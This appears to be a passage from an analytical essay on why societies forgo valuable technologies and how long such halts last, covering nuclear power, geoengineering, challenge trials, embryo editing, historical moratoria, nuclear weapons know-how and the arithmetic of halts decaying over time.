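Italy opened its first nuclear plants in the early 1960s and eventually had four. Voters turned against them in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the last two closed in 1990. A pro-nuclear government that took office in 2008 put the cost of this decision at more than €50 billion since the referendum, or about €2.4 billion a year. It wanted to build new reactors, so it had reason to choose a high figure. In 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94 percent of voters rejected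 its plans.

After Italy gave up its nuclear reactors, it became one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' nuclear plants, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026).

In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law authorises no reactors, but it gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that a group of French and Italian companies hopes to install a first small reactor by 2035. If they succeed, Italy's indefinite halt to nuclear power will have ended after 45 years without domestic plants.

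Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government then closed eight reactors at once and set a deadline for the rest, and the last three shut down in April 2023. Closing the plants was more expensive than declining to build them would have been, because Germany had already paid for construction, which is most of the cost of nuclear power, and would have gained immediately from keeping them.

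Coal plants and imports replaced most of the output Germany lost by closing its nuclear plants. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that this cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. They conclude that officials would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. An earlier version put the cost at about $12 billion a year, so the estimate is sensitive to method.

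World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that the same research also found that the phase-out raised electricity prices, which increased profits for most power producers. Customers paid those higher prices, and people living downwind of coal plants breathed dirtier air. Merkel's government had less to lose, since it was responding to large protests.

The voters also probably did not think they were giving anything up, since many believed that a reactor near them might explode. If they misjudged the danger, the German exit was more an expensive mistake than an act of restraint. It still shows that a rich industrial country can shut down a working technology and keep it shut down for years.

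In June 2026, former nuclear plant managers asked the German government to restart reactors. They rely on a report, prepared with help from a pro-nuclear association, which claims that up to 14 reactors could run again. But the managers admit that the operating companies have no interest in restarting them under current rules (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Crews are still dismantling the plants, which makes a restart more expensive each year.

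The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to complete and cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, and utilities then went decades without starting a reactor that they would finish. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, puts most of the blame on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules repeatedly, sometimes while a plant was half built. He is unsure whether the commission had no reason to care about new plants or whether opponents of nuclear power used the rules to stop them.

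Critics of the commission object to its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion, and to its requirement that exposure be kept as low as "reasonably achievable". They say the requirement has no natural limit, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper than its rivals, a plant can afford another precaution. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both principles. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends them and argues that the current push to weaken them serves the AI industry at the expense of safety.

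How much the rules raised costs is also disputed. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules only partly explained why the cost of containment buildings more than doubled. Regulation may still have contributed to the soft costs, because a builder may need more supervisors to satisfy an inspector. But interest rates were also high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, so American reactors would probably have become less attractive under any rules.

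Heninger estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year if nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity. He assumes that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American costs. Power from a new nuclear plant would then cost around $60 per megawatt-hour instead of $150, perhaps $20 less than power from coal. But power from natural gas also costs about $60, so nuclear plants would save almost nothing if they replaced gas instead. Gas was the main alternative, as its share of American electricity rose from 24 to 40 percent between 2010 and 2022.

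Gas therefore served utilities well as a substitute for nuclear power, but it served everybody else less well. On Heninger's figures, generating that fifth of the country's electricity from gas instead causes about 2,000 extra deaths and $20 billion in climate damage a year.

Data centres have since raised what buyers will pay for reliable, carbon-free power. According to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Crane on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Their owners closed all three early, largely because the electricity was too expensive. Two now have contracts with technology companies that will pay a premium. As in Dixit's model, the dormant plants are coming back because the expected price now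 justifies the cost of restarting them.

No company is yet known to have revived a commercial reactor after starting to decommission it. Holtec had loaded fuel into its Palisades reactor by the end of November 2026 but had not started it, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* criticizes the revival for serving the demands of AI almost exclusively. This is an overstatement, since Italy's government also cites climate targets and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the new buyers are a large part of the reason for the American restarts.

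### Solar geoengineering

Geoengineering means altering the planet's environment on a large scale to counteract climate change. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), people already remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, mainly by planting trees. Solar geoengineering would instead reflect some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had this effect and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

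AI Impacts estimates that spraying would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that its benefit to the world would be $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even with the highest cost and the lowest benefit in these ranges, the benefit would be 100 times the cost. Side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests might cost up to another $100 billion a year, which would reduce that ratio to about nine. The cooling would begin within months or years.

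These estimates assume that the risks are modest, which is disputed. Spraying could shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer, depending on the particles used. If a future government stopped suddenly, decades of suppressed warming could return within a few years. Heninger judges such risks much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. Breakthrough Energy's *Geoengineering quantified* lends this view some support on air pollution, describing research which found that the extra pollution from spraying would kill fewer people than the heat that spraying prevented. That comparison leaves out conflict between countries over who controls the temperature.

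Climate scientists did the most to hold solar geoengineering back. They observed a taboo on publishing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay that took the idea seriously. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Outdoor experiments were harder to carry out. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, after disputes about a patent and the lack of rules for such tests. Harvard researchers wanted to release a kilogram or two of chalk dust from a high balloon. In 2021 they planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would have released nothing. The Swedish Space Corporation called it off after objections from several environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous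 people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The objectors mainly feared that research would make deployment more likely, and that a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken the effort to cut emissions. The kilogram of chalk itself worried them less. Cutting emissions is the obvious substitute, but it is slow and far more expensive. Heninger doubts that the technology would weaken that effort much, because governments were already doing much less to cut emissions than a rational planner would. He thinks large countries hold back mainly because nobody has done the experiments that would measure the risks. The opponents have therefore blocked the technology at an early stage, without any government having to forbid its use.

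New funding is now weakening their position. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million in 2025 to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. That October, Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and the means to spread them, which it hopes to sell to governments. Chalmin (2026), writing for a group that campaigns against the technology, warns in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that research funding is "increasing massively". Campaigners have a motive to raise alarm, but the two sums support the claim. Some politicians are moving to restrict the technology, and Florida made geoengineering a crime in 2025.

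### Human challenge trials

People have slowed the use of human challenge trials but have not abandoned them. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and less time. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018. The method is now routine for some diseases, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes it as indispensable to the development of R21, a recent malaria vaccine.

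Speed mattered most during Covid-19, and more than 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials. Yet the first such trial began in Britain in early 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. It studied the course of the infection instead of testing a vaccine.

AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months sooner. Pfizer's final trial took about four months, from July to November 2020, and a challenge trial might have taken two. If the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, shortening it by two months would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and around 100,000 American lives.

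The two-month figure is optimistic because Heninger assumes that by July 2020 researchers could have finished their preparations, such as producing the virus to medical standards and finding a safe dose. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome only six months earlier, in January 2020, and Heninger reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. He considers a faster plan, which would have skipped the preparations and exposed volunteers directly to sick people, but he calls it very speculative.

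The estimate of lives saved is uncertain too. Heninger's other method, which compares American deaths in the pandemic's first and second years, suggests that vaccinating two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 lives, a fifth of the first estimate. Factories might also have been unable to supply many doses earlier. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that challenge trials might not have sped up vaccines at all, and that ordinary trials had produced several at unprecedented speed. The gain could well have been large, but nobody can be confident that it was achievable.

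Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people, could slow or stop these trials. The United States created the modern system in 1974 after several scandals. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and at the Willowbrook school, researchers infected disabled children with hepatitis. Patients today benefit from the protections that followed, even if the boards are sometimes too cautious.

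The public would have received most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine. Governments had already ordered the doses, so selling them two months earlier would mainly have brought the same sales forward. At a 10 percent discount rate, receiving $37 billion two months sooner is worth only about $600 million, less than the billions of dollars in extra profit that Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made. Beating a competitor might have been worth more, though challenge trials open to both companies would have helped both.

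### Human cloning and heritable embryo editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb they obtained from 277 attempts. Many governments soon banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. The United States has no national ban, although some states have their own bans. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never offered proof, and nobody has made a credible claim since.

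Animal cloning continued. An American company will clone a customer's dog for about $50,000, and polo players ride cloned horses. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two cloned monkeys, the only healthy infants from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. At a similar success rate in humans, each healthy child would require about 40 embryos and ten surrogate mothers, and most doctors would refuse for that reason alone.

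Almost everyone would also gain little from human cloning. Infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donors. A government that wanted copies of its best scientists would have to wait at least twenty years for the clones to grow up, and they might choose other careers. This fits the Mechanize essay's explanation that people can easily forgo a technology whose advantages arrive slowly. Because the gains would be so slow, no country needs to fear falling behind a rival that clones people.

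Heritable embryo editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants may inherit, could be worth more. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though a few allowed exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. In the United States, a budget clause that Congress first passed in 2015 and has kept renewing prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial.

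In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene so that the girls would resist HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already prevent infection from the father simply by washing the sperm before IVF, so the editing exposed the twins to risks for very little benefit. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited.

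A Chinese court found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. The bans had not stopped a determined scientist with a modest budget, and several American researchers who knew of his plans had not raised the alarm publicly. But the punishment and the almost universal condemnation deterred imitators, and no other scientist had openly repeated the experiment by the end of 2025.

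Embryo screening explains part of this restraint. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant disease gene, that chance is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. Most couples can therefore choose a healthy embryo without editing. Editing is necessary only for the few whose embryos would all inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have the same recessive illness.

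Gene editing would be more valuable if it could lower the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease, or raise intelligence. Each depends on hundreds or thousands of genes, and scientists do not understand their effects well enough to edit them safely. Parents would wait decades to learn whether the changes had worked. If they did work, many parents would be willing to pay for them, and governments might begin to worry about the abilities of other countries' children.

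Investors have started to fund research on embryo editing. The San Francisco company Preventive announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law might allow it. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, says it wants to prevent inherited diseases. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. Earlier that year, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

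Britain loosened its own rules slightly in 2015, when it legalised a technique that replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, with a donor's. Doctors reported the first eight births in July 2025. Daughters born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to their children, so Parliament has already allowed one inheritable change for a purpose it considered worthwhile.

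### How refusals take hold

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from Heninger's three studies, with the caveat that it sounds more confident than its author is. It gives most weight to social norms. Regulation is much stronger when breaking it would be shameful as well as illegal. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission would face worse than a fine, because doctors would shun it and it might not survive.

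Norms vary from place to place. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built enough reactors to supply about 70 percent of its electricity, while neighbouring Italy closed all of its own. Scientists, however, belong to an international community, so a norm among them can restrain research in many countries at once. They have the most influence while a field is young, because few other people understand it and the public and officials defer to them. The taboo on geoengineering was effective, but fragile enough that one prominent scientist broke it with a single essay.

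Accidents and scandals help to create and sustain norms. Opponents of nuclear power still point to Fukushima, although the Japanese government has attributed only one death to its radiation. AI Impacts is unsure whether such events change the course of a technology or merely give its opponents a memorable argument. Italy held each of its nuclear referendums soon after a nuclear accident, which suggests that accidents do affect a technology's course, or at least the timing.

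Regulators and ethics boards have their own reason to be cautious, because people blame them if they approve something harmful but seldom notice if they delay something good. Suppose a study has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm and otherwise brings $10 million of benefit. Its expected net benefit to society is $8.9 million. But if the board feels 10 percent of any harm as blame and only 0.5 percent of any benefit as credit, it expects about $100,000 of blame and $50,000 of credit, so it rejects the study.

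This asymmetry prevents people who would profit from a technology from deciding whether to allow it, which is useful if the technology is dangerous, but it holds back safe technologies equally well. The boards' incentives also matter only where people need permission, and no such board has authority over a government that decides to spray particles into the stratosphere.

A refusal can also make itself cheaper to maintain. Most technologies become less expensive as people build more of them, often by a constant fraction each time the total doubles:

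cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

With a learning rate of 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent each time the number of plants built doubles. An industry that grows from 10 plants to 640 doubles six times, which cuts its cost to 26 percent of the original. If opponents stop it at 40 plants, after two doublings, the cost is still 64 percent of the original, about two and a half times as high. Investors then conclude from the price that the technology was never very good. Nuclear power seems to have followed this path. Its cost fell with experience until around 1970 and then rose, and the shortage of new plants gave builders little chance to improve. Geoengineering is held back in a similar way, because its opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe and also oppose the experiments that might show that it is.

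This makes restraint and dormancy hard to tell apart, because one can lead to the other. People may first refuse a technology on principle and later leave it unused because it is expensive, when it is expensive only because they refused it. The loss of learning need not be permanent, though, since another country can build the plants and gain the experience, and the country that held back can then buy the improved design.

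### What the refusers stood to gain

Society would have gained hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars from some of these technologies, but the people able to act might have received little of it. AI Impacts cannot tell whether the temptation they faced was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

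Rough calculations support this doubt. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use, Heninger's switch from coal to nuclear power would bring about $200 billion a year in lives saved, $30 billion in avoided climate damage and $16 billion in cheaper electricity. Only the cheaper electricity, about 7 percent of the total, would show up on electricity bills, and the companies building the reactors would keep only part of it. For the Covid-19 vaccines, the $600 million that Pfizer might have gained from an earlier start is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the lowest estimate of what the United States would have saved. In both cases, the companies' share of the benefit is about as low as the share that discourages ordinary inventors, or lower.

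Geoengineering fits this explanation less well. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, which is little reason to risk an international crisis. But it bases this estimate on what countries now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. If the benefit were at least $1 trillion a year and countries shared it in proportion to their economies, a country with 15 percent of the world economy would gain at least $150 billion a year, for a cost of at most $10 billion plus its share of the side effects. Several governments could afford that alone, and they would not need to capture any of the benefit to other countries to come out ahead. They also have no substitute that works as fast.

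Geoengineering therefore comes closest of the four to being a counterexample to determinism, but it falls short. Most of the benefit is decades away, because the worst damage from warming is still to come, and no government seems to have concluded that it would gain an overwhelming advantage. The country doing the spraying would also face some of the dangers, such as failed rains, so its caution is partly self-interest. Scientists have discussed the idea openly for only about twenty years. A harder test of restraint will come if a government facing a series of deadly heatwaves can buy a working system from a company like Stardust.

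## How long a halt can last

A halt starts with one decision, often made soon after an accident or a warning has frightened people. For the halt to last, that decision has to be repeated, eventually by people who do not remember the accident, while its opponents may need to win only once. For example, a government that turned down a planet-cooling system from a company like Stardust would have to turn it down again after the next heatwave, and so would each of its successors.

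### The arithmetic of survival

If a halt has the same risk of failing every year, its chance of surviving is

chance of survival = (1 − yearly risk)^years

If a halt has a 1 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. For a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent.

A halt is less likely to last if any one of several countries can end it by going ahead alone, because the exponent becomes the number of years times the number of countries. With five countries, each 1 percent likely to defect in a given year, the halt has only an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, each of the five countries could defect only about once in 4,700 years on average.

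| Each country's yearly risk of defecting | One country, 50 years | One country, 100 years | Five countries, 50 years | Five countries, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 29% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |

The right-hand columns assume that the countries decide independently. In practice, a discovery that makes the technology cheaper tempts all of them at once. If the five countries only ever defected in the same years, the halt would have a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years, the same as with one country, instead of 8 percent. But a country that suspects a rival of cheating is more likely to cheat too, so a risk that starts at 1 percent may rise.

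The formula also assumes that the first defection ends the halt. If the other countries noticed and reversed nine defections out of ten, the five-country halt would have a 78 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

Nobody knows a halt's yearly risk of ending when it begins, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average risk would imply. Suppose half of all halts are sturdy, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and half are fragile, with a risk of 5 percent. If every halt had the average risk of about 2.6 percent, 8 percent would last a century. With the mix, 46 percent would last that long, because most of the sturdy halts would survive even though nearly all the fragile ones would end. A halt that had already lasted 50 years would have a 93 percent chance of being sturdy. A long record is therefore evidence that a halt will continue, as long as the conditions that protected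 it have not changed.

### Moratoriums that people soon lifted

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett divides moratoriums into those that end quickly and those that become indefinite legal bans. One of his examples of the first kind is the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. In July of that year, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment, one of which would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The committee also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next. At that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

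The forbidden research was clearly valuable. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patent earned about $255 million in licence fees. In 1978 scientists used the method to make human insulin. But researchers observing the moratorium gave up only a few months of work, and they wanted to start again. According to AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the rules have loosened since Asilomar but are still stricter than before the moratorium.

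Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, and the controversial kind makes dangerous viruses more contagious or deadlier to learn how they might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had the health department review risky proposals individually.

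The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument over gain-of-function research. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy, and the White House then missed its own deadline of early September. Barnett, writing in 2023, could reasonably count the 2014 pause as over, but a new form of it began about seven years after it ended. The research has little commercial value, so stopping it loses little money, though its supporters value it for the warning it might give of a pandemic. The pauses also withheld only federal money, so a privately funded or foreign laboratory could continue.

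### Moratoriums that became lasting law

Barnett's main example of a moratorium that became law is the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, but the transition was less smooth than he implies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the next month, and the United States soon followed in resuming tests. The three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and growing public alarm about radioactive fallout. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

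France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the original three did not resume atmospheric testing. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. Under the simple survival formula, the treaty would have counted as a failure from the start because two nuclear powers never joined it.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted partly because its members gave up little of military value. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing. Underground tests cost more and made some effects harder to study, but designers could still use them to improve their weapons. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can stop using a harmful method for over sixty years, but weak evidence that they could give up the activity itself.

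The ban on mining in Antarctica also began as a temporary measure. In 1977 the countries that govern the continent under the Antarctic Treaty agreed not to mine while they negotiated rules for it. They finished a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under supervision, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. The countries then agreed on the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which took effect in 1998 and forbids all mineral activity except scientific research.

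The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any of the governing countries may call a conference to review it, but they cannot remove the ban unless binding rules on mining are ready to replace it. If a country's proposed change did not take effect within three years, that country could give two years' notice and leave the protocol that contains the ban. The ban is still in force, but Russia's seabed surveys, which it describes as scientific, have made other governments suspicious.

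So far the ban has cost the protocol's members almost nothing. Nobody has found a deposit in Antarctica that would clearly be profitable to mine, and the ice is about two kilometres thick on average. Companies would probably have left the minerals alone even without a ban, so for now the case is close to dormancy. The members did give up the option to mine if prices rise or machinery improves, and the protocol will face its first serious test if that option becomes valuable.

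### Halts that weakened after a long time

The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan restricted the production and ownership of firearms, and designs barely improved. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists this as a 250-year ban, and Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous, but "ban" is too strong. From 1607 the shogunate controlled who could make guns and placed most orders itself. Lords still kept guns in their armouries, and the historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept large numbers to scare boars and deer away from crops.

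The restrictions lasted because guns had lost most of their military value inside Japan. The shogunate put down its last large rebellion in 1638, and more than two centuries of peace followed. A lord who secretly built up an arsenal would have risked losing his domain for weapons he had no use for in peacetime. The arrival of Perry's ships in 1853 made guns worth having again, and rival lords were soon buying modern rifles from foreign merchants.

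American limits on supersonic flight have weakened for a different reason. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission, because the resulting shock wave, or sonic boom, startles people and can break windows. Even then, the agency accepted that better technology might justify changing the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

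In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, by 3 December (Federal Register, 2025). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA did not publish a proposal until July 2026 and was taking public comments on it until 17 August, so the ban was still in force more than eight months after the deadline for its repeal.

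The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. A civil aircraft could fly faster than sound if the pressure of its boom at the ground was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The boom of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, was about eighteen times as strong. Pilots can meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The US Department of Transportation calls the ban outdated, citing such techniques, better technology and growing commercial interest.

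Supporters of the 1973 ban would keep most of what they wanted, because Concorde's boom would still be illegal. A halt that targets a side effect loses its purpose once engineers remove the side effect. This is a more hopeful way for a halt to end than a military threat, but it is possible only when the harm can be separated from the benefit. A quieter supersonic airliner still carries passengers quickly, whereas a nuclear weapon that could not destroy a city would be useless to most of the governments that want one.

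It is unclear how much the supersonic ban cost. Concorde could legally fly at twice the speed of sound over the oceans until it retired in 2003, yet only 14 entered airline service and nobody built a successor. That suggests fuel and development costs would have kept supersonic travel rare even without the ban. But the ban also closed the routes between America's coasts to supersonic flights, which made a successor harder to justify. Greenberg Traurig reports an FAA estimate that the new rule would save the industry $1.57 million and the agency about $850,000. Those sums cover only permit processing, so they don't measure what faster flights would be worth to passengers.

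### Whether a technology can be forgotten

Japan's gunsmiths fell behind but never forgot how to make a gun. If people did forget how to make a technology during a halt, anyone who wanted to resume would have to reinvent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this could happen with nuclear weapons, because designers have to learn the tacit part of their work from each other or by trial and error.

MacKenzie gives a longer version of the argument, written with Spinardi, in *Knowing Machines*. It begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943, physicists there understood the principle of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it to new recruits in five lectures. An early plan for the laboratory provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental physicists and their assistants. In less than three years, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

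Most of the unexpected work at Los Alamos was practical. The scientists had hoped to buy a gun from the military that could fire two pieces of uranium together, but none was suitable, so they had to design one. They had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and how to melt plutonium without ruining the container. In 1944 they abandoned a plutonium gun because plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons.

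Four decades later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these were not enough. One said that the programs accounted for at best 95 percent of what happened in an explosion, and sometimes only half. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had roughly fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he could not.

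Countries that tried to copy a bomb also struggled. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. They still took four years to build their own, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years and had to change the design. American officials believe China gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to make its explosive system work.

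A later American case supports the argument. Around 2000, the United States began to refurbish its W76 warheads, which contain a secret material known as Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the manufacturing process remained and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Workers followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually learned that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients that nobody had known was important. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost about $69 million to solve. The case shows that a nuclear power can lose the knowledge needed to make part of a weapon and later recover it.

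MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of the objections to their argument themselves. Designers who stress the need for experience may be trying to protect their jobs or prevent a ban on testing, though colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge. The length of a national programme is also a poor measure of how hard design is, because most of the effort goes into producing plutonium or enriched uranium. The first test by each new nuclear state seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill comes only from practice. The embarrassing early failures came from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first bomb was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had access to the written records of Los Alamos but was trying something new.

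Some knowledge would survive any halt. Soviet leaders turned a modest research project into a crash programme in 1945 because Hiroshima had proved that an atomic bomb would work, and people are unlikely to forget that it does. The nuclear power industry would preserve many of the skills needed to handle uranium and plutonium, and makers of anti-tank weapons would still understand shaped explosions. A government can also buy equipment that the first bomb makers had to build. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it had no bomb by 1991, after some fifteen years of work, partly because it was short of skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

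A group that wanted only a crude bomb might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued that someone with enough plutonium could assemble one around a pair of kitchen mixing bowls. He later signed a more cautious assessment, and nobody is known to have tried. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a quick, crude device is possible, but note that American intelligence knew about South Africa's programme even though it took some short cuts like these.

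The well-documented nuclear weapons programmes after the American one took between four and nine years, so forgetting how to build the bomb would probably delay a determined state by years rather than centuries. That delay could still be very useful. Other countries would have little time to respond to an arsenal rebuilt in six months, but a six-year effort would involve factories, thousands of staff and many chances to be noticed. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare lost tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without preventing it. They also think lasting disarmament would require control of plutonium and enriched uranium, and governments that believe they are safer without the bomb.

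### What wears a halt down and what strengthens it

Falling costs weaken a halt in a way that is easy to calculate. Many bans work by making an activity more expensive, because anyone who continues has to hide or use inferior equipment. If a ban multiplies the cost by k, and the underlying cost halves every h years, the cost returns to its old level after

h × log₂(k) years

A ban that makes a technology ten times as expensive loses its effect in about 66 years if costs halve every 20 years, but in about 8 years if they halve every two and a half years, which is roughly the historical pace for computing.

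As costs fall, more countries and companies also become able to break the halt. Fifty that each have a 0.1 percent chance of defecting in a given year pose about the same risk as five that each have a 1 percent chance. A treaty can therefore become less secure as more members become able to defect, even if each one becomes less likely to do so.

Progress in related fields is hard to prevent because those fields have their own uses. People improved computers for reasons unrelated to Iraq's bomb programme, even though better computers could help Iraq design a bomb. Some of the atmospheric modelling behind quieter supersonic flight would also have happened anyway. New governments bring new priorities, and three American presidents have changed the policy on gain-of-function research four times since 2014. The forbidden technology may also become more valuable, as guns did in Japan in 1853 and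 as nuclear power has with the growth of data centres.

AI Impacts argues that a temporary ban tends to last because it changes the balance of political power. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the end date approaches and now has the advantage of defending existing law. The industry that opposed the ban has less money to lobby with. Legislators also get more credit for responding to a new problem than for repealing an old rule.

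A ban also drives away the people who might revive the technology. Investors can return within months, but students choose other careers and experienced workers leave the field. Companies that sell a substitute gain a reason to defend the ban. Barnett adds that a government may demand proof of safety before it lifts a halt, which may be impossible to provide. He also warns that people with other motives, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs, could take over a campaign for a short pause and prolong the pause.

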